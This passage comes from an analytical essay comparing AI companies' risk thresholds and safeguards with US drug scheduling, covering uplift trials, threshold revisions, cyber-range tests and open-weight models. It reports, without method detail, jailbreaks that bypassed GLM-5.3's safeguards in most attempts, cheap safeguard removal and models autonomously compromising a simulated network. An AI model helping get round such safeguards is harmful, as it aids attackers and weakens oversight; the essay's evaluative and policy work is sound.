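Uplift here is a group's average score divided by the internet-only group's score. Anthropic had estimated that an uplift of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would significantly increase it. Opus 4's uplift was just under 2.8. A company that wanted proof of danger before strengthening its safeguards could have released the model with the old ones.

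But the margins of error were wide. The uplift would be 6.3-fold if the true scores were 76% with Opus 4 and 12% without it, but only 1.3-fold if they were 50% and 38%. Those combinations are extreme, but they show that a small trial leaves a wide range of uplifts possible.

The trial was also poorly suited to proving that the model was dangerous. With the internet-only group at 25%, even perfect plans would have given an uplift of 4, so the average scores could hardly have reached Anthropic's upper figure of 5. And making a working weapon takes much more than a good plan. Anthropic also looked at other evidence, including tests of virology knowledge and the opinions of experts who questioned the model, and some of these tests gave conflicting results.

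So the decision depended more on the standard of proof than on the trial. Caution also had fairly minor drawbacks in this case, because the new classifiers blocked a narrow range of questions about weapons and Anthropic could still sell the model. Claude Sonnet 4, released on the same day, kept the weaker safeguards.

Anthropic had changed the security standard eight days earlier. Version 2.1 had required protection against all insiders except the most sophisticated of those working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders acting on their own or any insider whom a state had compromised. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety group Redwood Research, complained that Anthropic had quietly lowered the standard at the last minute so that it could meet it.

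Anthropic answered in its changelog that its concern was large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It argued that this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets around the safeguards, than through theft by one of a few employees. The argument makes sense, but it would have made just as much sense in October 2024, when Anthropic revised the list of attackers that ASL-3 had to stop. Anthropic cited no new evidence in its explanation, which raises the suspicion that it noticed the problem only when it had to comply.

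The safeguards also worked less well than Anthropic first believed. Anthropic later disclosed that its classifiers had a gap for eleven months before it noticed, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A model can therefore be in the right tier without getting the protection meant for that tier.

### OpenAI's Astra and the British test

OpenAI has also treated models as High because it could not rule out a danger. It did this with ChatGPT agent for biology in July 2025 and with GPT-5.3-Codex for cybersecurity in February 2026. Both times it described the rating as a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

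OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, applied the same reasoning to the highest rating. The night before, the company had concluded from expert assessments and tests from the previous few days that it couldn't rule out Critical abilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It gave Astra the Critical rating 25 days later.

The UK AI Security Institute supplied outside evidence in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026). A cyber range is a simulated network that testers can safely let a model attack. This one imitated a company with hardened defenses, and its designers hadn't planted a way in. Both Astra models took over the network without human help in every run they completed, and did original security research along the way. The median attack by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168.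 OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never taken over the network.

The test was easier than a real attack because OpenAI's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. The test also covered only one network, while the first part of OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to many systems. The result better fits the second part, which covers new kinds of attack. The institute thinks its result supports the Critical rating for both models, and that seems right, since every completed run succeeded.

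Outside evidence of this kind is less useful when it arrives after a model's release. The institute published its result three months after OpenAI's rating and about two weeks after the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. If the result had contradicted the rating, people would already have been using the model.

In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network. Two models have now beaten the institute's hardest range in every completed run, so success there can't show whether the next model is better. The institute can add active defenders or build a harder network, but it has to do so before the next rating.

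OpenAI treated Astra as Critical without waiting for certainty or redefining the rating to exclude it. But the company was already rewriting the framework, so a different definition of Critical may apply to Astra's successors.

### The threshold for automated research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research had a more complicated history, because the company changed the definition several times while its tests were running out.

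| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 10, 2026 | Anthropic says that Claude Opus 4.6 doesn't cross the threshold, but that this is getting harder to judge |
| February 24 | Version 3.0 drops the threshold and keeps a higher one |
| April 2 | Version 3.1 clarifies the higher threshold |
| July 8 | Version 3.4 narrows it |
| August 14 | Anthropic reports that AI progress has sped up by a factor of less than 2 |
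| November 5 | METR, an outside evaluator, finds it plausible that models had crossed the threshold by July 15 |
| November 10 | Anthropic says that it has met the threshold, based on what it expects |

The threshold that Anthropic dropped in February applied to any model that could fully do the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the automated tests. According to its system card, the finding that it hadn't crossed the threshold rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

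The survey was weak evidence for ruling out that the model had crossed the threshold. The people surveyed knew the work well, but they also had a stake in the company, and Anthropic described such assessments as more subjective than it would like. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to identify the main risks from misaligned models and explain in writing how it had reduced them. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, so it did much of the work that a positive finding would have required.

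Version 3.0 appeared two weeks later and removed both the threshold and the duty to write the case. Anthropic's first Risk Report, also from February, argued that the risk of its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion.

In April Anthropic clarified its remaining threshold, which referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. Some readers had taken this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, but Anthropic said it meant doubling the rate of progress itself.

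In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) assumes that researchers' labor and computing for experiments matter about equally to finding better algorithms. Under that assumption, a company would need 3² = 9 times as much labor to find them three times as fast.

In Anthropic's example of a normal year, computing and algorithms each improve 3-fold. If researchers became twice as productive, they would find better algorithms √2, or about 1.4, times as fast. Algorithms would then improve about 4.7-fold, and AI overall about 14-fold. The threshold requires an 81-fold improvement. With computing still growing 3-fold, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of progress in one. Researchers would need to be about nine times as productive to achieve that. Cotra thinks the figure would now be closer to ten, since each new improvement is harder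 to find than the last.

The clarification ruled out a reading under which Anthropic would have crossed the threshold much sooner. It was still fair, because the original wording referred to progress, not productivity.

The July change is more debatable. Suppose other sources of improvement were running out and AI progress would have slowed to half its normal rate, but AI tools kept it at the normal rate. Progress would be twice as fast as without AI, but no faster than before. Under version 3.4, this doesn't meet the threshold. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady rate doesn't suggest that this has begun. But a company in that position would depend heavily on AI to do its research, which is a danger in itself.

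By August the best of Anthropic's task-based tests had saturated, and the remaining measures gave conflicting results. Mowshowitz notes that an unreleased model scored 62.8% on a test of whether it could replace the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. On Anthropic's index of general ability it was only 1.5 points ahead, about a month of normal progress. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities of this kind are getting harder to measure in general.

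Anthropic had put the speed-up at less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner, METR saw the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking they hadn't. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, read METR's findings from October as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by then.

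From 2024, Anthropic's policy required a case that a model was far enough below each threshold. Version 3.4 instead treats the research threshold as met if the company "determines" that it is. On paper, at least, this shifts the burden of proof, so uncertain evidence now favors the less restrictive result. For example, a factor of 1.97 is not enough to show a doubling, but it is too close to 2 to rule one out.

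The current version is stricter in one respect, because a forecast is enough to cross the threshold. Anthropic used this provision in November. It had told investors on October 26 that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened. Relying on expected progress is sensible when measurements lag behind events, but it makes the finding nearly impossible for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

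By then, Anthropic was also freer to announce that it had crossed a threshold. Its old policy had planned, at higher levels, to protect its models against theft by most state-backed attackers, but this had become a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic itself was left with a list of ambitious projects and more outside review. This fits GovAI's account of the incentives, since the company declared that it had met the threshold only after removing the most expensive consequences.

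### Better evidence or a better fit

The DEA and HHS each introduced a new test for accepted medical use while a marijuana case was open, and people who disliked the results accused them of choosing a test to suit the drug. But both agencies had to defend their tests in documents that courts could review.

AI developers defend their revisions by pointing out that the early thresholds were guesses. In 2023 nobody had seen a model that could do a large part of a researcher's job, so the people who wrote the thresholds had to describe abilities that didn't exist yet. Anthropic called its policy a living document from the start, and it admits that the threshold for automated research has been hard to define. A company that kept a threshold based on a bad guess would spend money guarding against the wrong danger.

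The defense is strongest for changes like the one to self-copying. Anthropic had described that threshold as provisional, and it kept monitoring the ability after dropping it as a trigger. The defense is weaker for the insider rule of May 2025, because the company has not publicly reported learning anything new about insiders and it benefited from the change within days.

The threshold that Anthropic dropped in February 2026 falls in between. The evidence had become hard to interpret, and a definition that staff can apply only by asking each other is a poor one. But Anthropic had faced similar uncertainty about Opus 4 nine months earlier, and it treated that model as if it had crossed the threshold. It could have done the same in 2026. It most likely didn't because the consequences would have been harder to manage. ASL-3 safeguards were nearly ready in May 2025, while the lower research threshold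 was the first step toward commitments that Anthropic no longer thought it could keep on its own.

Timing alone doesn't prove that a company fitted a rule to its product. Developers release models so often that almost any revision will come shortly before a release, and new models often reveal flaws in the old wording. It would help to know how the pending model would have been rated under both versions of the rule. The Anthropic report of August 2026 describes the revised thresholds, so readers can at least see that the wording changed.

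Mowshowitz no longer expects developers to follow their thresholds literally. He expects a company to change or work around a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed it even if the model stays below. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions so far, but he wants a much higher bar for changing a rule while a case is pending. He also wants companies to accept real disadvantages from thresholds they have come to regard as mistaken. He would still let companies loosen rules, because a company that could never relax a rule would have to avoid strict ones from the start.

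## Where drugs and AI models differ

Anthropic revised its policy eight times in less than three years, while Congress has kept the same test of medical use since 1970. This contrast comes partly from who writes the rules and partly from differences between drugs and AI models. Because of those differences, some lessons from drug scheduling don't apply to AI models.

### Speed

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without human help, and gave it only to selected partners for defensive work. By late September the Chinese company Zhipu had released GLM-5.3, a model with similar abilities that anyone could download. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) puts the interval at five months, whereas the marijuana petition of 1972 lasted almost 22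 years.

Delay also favors different sides in the two systems. Marijuana stayed in Schedule I while officials considered the petitions, so delay kept the stricter rule in force. A released AI model stays in use while people argue about its rating, so delay usually helps the developer. Missing deadlines are therefore an even more serious problem for AI than for drugs, but the harm will more often come from a tier that is too low.

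A rating can also become too strict as other models catch up. For example, withholding Mythos Preview prevented less harm once attackers could download GLM-5.3. A drug, by contrast, doesn't become safer for its users when a rival drug appears. Somebody therefore needs to review each AI rating within months and consider both raising and lowering it.

### Stability

Fentanyl is the same molecule today as when chemists first made it around 1960. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) points out that regulators can combine the experiences of thousands of patients only because the patients took the same thing. But developers and customers can change an AI model after testing. They can fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller set of examples) or connect it to software that gives it tools and a memory. It often isn't clear when a modified model should count as a new one.

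Marijuana has become stronger, and underground chemists sell new variants of fentanyl, but each variant is a fixed molecule that a laboratory can tell apart from the last one. Two copies of an AI model, by contrast, can have the same name but very different abilities if one customer has given its copy a web browser and a set of hacking tools.

Evidence about a drug stays relevant for decades, which is one of the main advantages of drug scheduling. Evidence about an AI model can become outdated sooner because users can add tools and training that change what the model can do. This strengthens the argument for controlling whole classes of variants, since a rule that covered only the exact model a company tested would be easy to avoid. Testers also have to guess which tools and training users will add, and rate the model with those included.

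A developer that runs a model on its own computers can fix a fault for every user overnight, whereas a drug company can't alter tablets that people already have at home. The developer can therefore tolerate some mistakes that a drug company can't, as long as it notices them. It loses this advantage once people have downloaded the model, because it can't change their copies.

### Evidence before anyone has used the product

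Officials usually schedule a drug after people have taken it for years, but developers rate a model before releasing it. Carpenter and Ezell consider this mismatch perhaps the greatest obstacle to regulating AI the way the FDA regulates medicines. Regulators know the common ways a medicine can hurt people, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often each happens. With a frontier model, they may not be able to list the possible harms, let alone estimate how likely they are.

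Testers also tend to look for disasters somebody has already imagined. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American regulators ran stress tests on the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but the tests didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

HHS had figures on deaths and hospital stays per marijuana user, but no such figures exist for an unreleased AI model. The DEA's case against MGM-16, an opioid it banned before finding any on sale, is a closer match because it was largely a forecast. An AI rating is also a forecast, so it needs checking against what happens after release.

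Medicine's record on such checks is poor. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study by Thomas Moore and Curt Furberg of drugs the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 (31%) of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies. The FDA could withdraw these companies' products, and few AI companies face that much pressure.

### Many small harms or one rare disaster

Drug deaths mostly happen one at a time, to people who took the drug. The worst outcomes that AI thresholds are meant to prevent would be rare and would kill many people who had never used the model. This can justify a different balance between the risk of controlling a safe product too tightly and the risk of controlling a dangerous one too loosely.

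In the example below, all the numbers are invented. Losses are in deaths, and the right choice costs nothing.

| | Drug | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if controls are loose and the product is dangerous | 300 | 500 (a 1% chance of an attack that kills 50,000) |
| Loss if controls are strict and the product is safe | 200, because patients go untreated | 5, because safeguards slow some medical research |
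| Chance that the product is dangerous | 10% | 10% |
| Expected loss with loose controls | 0.1 × 300 = 30 | 0.1 × 500 = 50 |
| Expected loss with strict controls | 0.9 × 200 = 180 | 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 |
| Better choice | Loose controls | Strict controls |

The evidence of danger is equally weak for the drug and the model, but loose controls are better for the drug and strict controls are better for the model. Let L be the loss from loose controls on something dangerous, and S the loss from strict controls on something safe. Strict controls are better when the chance of danger is above S ÷ (S + L). This threshold is 200 ÷ 500 = 40% for the drug and 5 ÷ 505, or about 1%, for the model.

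One lesson from drug scheduling therefore reverses for AI models. The DEA tended to keep a drug in Schedule I until somebody proved its medical value, which did a lot of damage to marijuana research. A similar presumption in favor of restriction may be right for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, and Anthropic adopted one for Claude Opus 4.

But most of the gap between the cutoffs arises because a false alarm about the model does little harm. The size of the disaster matters less, because the losses from loose controls, 300 and 500, aren't far apart. If unnecessary safeguards caused 500 deaths by delaying medicines, the model's cutoff would rise from 1% to 50%.

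The cutoff also depends on the chance of an attack, which nobody knows. If that chance were 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 100, the expected loss from loose controls would be half a death, and strict controls would make sense only if the model were more than 91% likely to be dangerous. Experience wouldn't settle the question quickly, because even if the chance of a disaster were 1% every year, ten years without one would be about 90% likely.

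There are two reasons to be more cautious than this arithmetic suggests. It gives 50,000 deaths in one attack the same weight as 50,000 separate deaths, although a single attack could overwhelm hospitals and cause further deaths. It also leaves out that many drug users accept some risk, while the victims of an attack accept none. But many AI harms, such as fraud and ordinary computer break-ins, are frequent and limited. Officials can count those much as they count overdoses, so there is less reason to act on weak evidence in those cases.

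### Who bears the burden and who does the grading

American police made about 1.56 million arrests for drug offenses in 2019, according to FBI figures that Lawrence and Pozen cite. Tens of millions of people break drug laws each year, and hardly any of these crimes has a victim who reports it, so the police have wide discretion over whom to pursue. Lawrence and Pozen connect this to intrusive searches and to the concentration of enforcement in Black and brown neighborhoods.

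AI tiers place duties on a small number of developers. If a classifier wrongly blocks a student's biology question, the student gets a refusal, not a criminal record. The civil-liberties argument against overly strict drug schedules is therefore much weaker when applied to current AI tiers. It would become strong again if a government criminalized possession of a model's weights, because the police would then have to search private computers for copies.

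A small industry is also easier to supervise, but Carpenter and Ezell note that nobody watched AI developers nearly as closely as banks in 2022, when American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners.

Self-grading is only partly a difference between AI models and drugs, because drug companies also run most of the trials of their own products. The FDA, however, can see the results and makes the decision. Even with that check, manufacturers have found ways to shape the evidence, which Lawrence and Pozen call the pharma problem. Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, ghostwrote research, funded patient groups that looked independent and hired former DEA officials. Opioid prescribing rose fourfold in about ten years. The risk of skewed evidence is greater when an AI company rates its own model.

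In *Institutional Design, Drug Policy, and the Limits of Abstraction*, Gillespie and Oliva (2026) accept much of Lawrence and Pozen's framework but object that blaming the opioid crisis mainly on drug companies leaves out many other causes. This is a fair correction to the history, but it doesn't refute the narrower point that a seller with a lot to gain is a poor judge of its own product.

Some outsiders do grade AI models, as the UK did in its cyber tests of OpenAI's Astra. In July 2026 the British and American government institutes also assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model (one whose developer publishes its weights). According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), one test measured whether a model can turn a software flaw it is given into a working attack.

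Open-weight models are the easiest for outsiders to examine, since a government can run its own copy without the developer's permission and retrain it to remove the safeguards. They are also the hardest to control, because anyone else can do the same.

### The prohibition problem

The best-known obstacle to drug control that Lawrence and Pozen describe is the "prohibition problem," in which bans tend to backfire when people keep wanting the product. People with an addiction don't reliably buy less when the price or the penalty rises, so the trade moves to illegal sellers. Tougher enforcement then gives those sellers a reason to offer smaller and stronger products, which are easier to hide. Drug policy writers call this the iron law of prohibition. Illegal products also have no quality control, so buyers often don't know what they are taking.

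Lawrence and Pozen use opioids as their main example. By the late 2000s, when officials and doctors restricted prescription painkillers, more than 20,000 Americans a year were dying of opioid overdoses. Some users turned to heroin, and by 2017 yearly deaths were close to 50,000. Pressure on the heroin supply encouraged the move to fentanyl, and deaths reached nearly 80,000 in 2023 before falling in 2024. The sequence fits the theory, but the crackdowns can't account for the whole increase because poverty, trauma and isolation also drove the crisis.

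Prohibition can succeed under some conditions. The sedative methaqualone, sold as Quaalude, became a club drug in the 1970s, and the DEA largely wiped out the market. Lawrence and Pozen attribute this success to the fact that demand hadn't had time to become established and people could still get safer sedatives such as Valium.

AI meets neither condition very well. More than a billion people already use it, and the best substitute for a restricted model isn't necessarily safer.

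### Chinese models in American companies

In November 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They borrowed the language of drugs for their press release, the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

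The companies' answers show that this use has become routine. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and one summarizes roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that have each cost it at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one of them, part of a larger system, could take six months.

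Six months of engineering work is a switching cost, which is quite different from a compulsion. The companies chose these models because they were cheap, easy to adapt and good enough. No American risk tier stops a developer from selling Airbnb a model that summarizes phone calls. The findings therefore show that a second supply of models already exists, not that AI safety rules have backfired. Customers could turn to that supply if American rules made American models much more expensive or less useful.

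A ban on the Chinese models would be hard to enforce. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers anything, so officials couldn't find the users by tracing payments. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) adds that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

The committees' recommendations are narrower than a general ban. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees would bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and that they want a national effort to build American open-weight models. The American models would give customers a substitute, as Valium did for Quaalude users. Lawrence and Pozen similarly want new schedules that would allow some nonmedical drug use under legal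 controls. But an American open-weight model would reduce dependence on China without reducing misuse, unless its safeguards were much harder to remove.

### What attackers can download

Attackers have more reason than Airbnb to care about safeguards. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but a US government center at NIST also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks. The House committees estimated that removing its safeguards altogether would cost a few thousand dollars in computing.

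GLM-5.3 is still weaker than the leading closed models. It completed 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. This is a serious ability, but closed models' safeguards can still usefully block a lot that GLM-5.3 can't do.

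The leak has probably begun to do harm outside the laboratory. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. It's hard to know how much the model added, since skilled attackers broke into banks before such tools existed.

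These cases support part of the comparison with drug bans. If one developer blocks a dangerous request, a determined attacker can try it on another developer's model. The iron law of prohibition fits less well. A crackdown on heroin encouraged the use of fentanyl, a stronger drug, but blocking requests to Claude doesn't make GLM-5.3 more powerful.

### Why AI may still be easier to control

A person can grow marijuana in a closet, but training a frontier model takes a large data center, a lot of electricity and thousands of specialized chips. Carpenter and Ezell argue that companies that rent out computing power could notice such a project even if the developer didn't report it. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips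 to China since October 2022, though it has changed the rules several times.

The Quaalude case also shows that a drug can be easier to control when its supply is concentrated. Only a few countries had factories that made methaqualone powder. In the early 1980s a DEA official, Gene Haislip, persuaded their governments to stop production, and illegal sellers couldn't easily replace the powder.

A Quaalude dealer needed a steady supply of powder because people use up pills, but a model's weights remain after each use. Chip controls can delay the next model and limit how many copies people run at once, but they can't take back a model that is already public. Running a model also takes far less computing than training it.

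Chip controls may even produce a mild version of the iron law, because they give developers a reason to get more out of fewer chips or to learn from other companies' models. The House committees cite federal findings that Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and copy their abilities. Carpenter and Ezell also warn that developers could move to countries with weaker rules.

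The gap between open and closed models gives a rough idea of how much time remains. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts it at four to eight months overall. For cyber abilities, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives four to seven months for two recent Chinese models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The narrower cyber gap doesn't prove that the chip controls failed, since the gap might have closed entirely without them.

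A delay of a few months would achieve little in drug control, because people's bodies don't become resistant to fentanyl while the DEA holds back a new variant. Delaying the release of an AI model can give people time to make software safer. While Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, its partners used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, although each remained dangerous until somebody fixed it. A similar delay would probably help less against biological weapons, since developing a vaccine and getting it to millions of people usually takes longer than open models take to catch up with closed ones.
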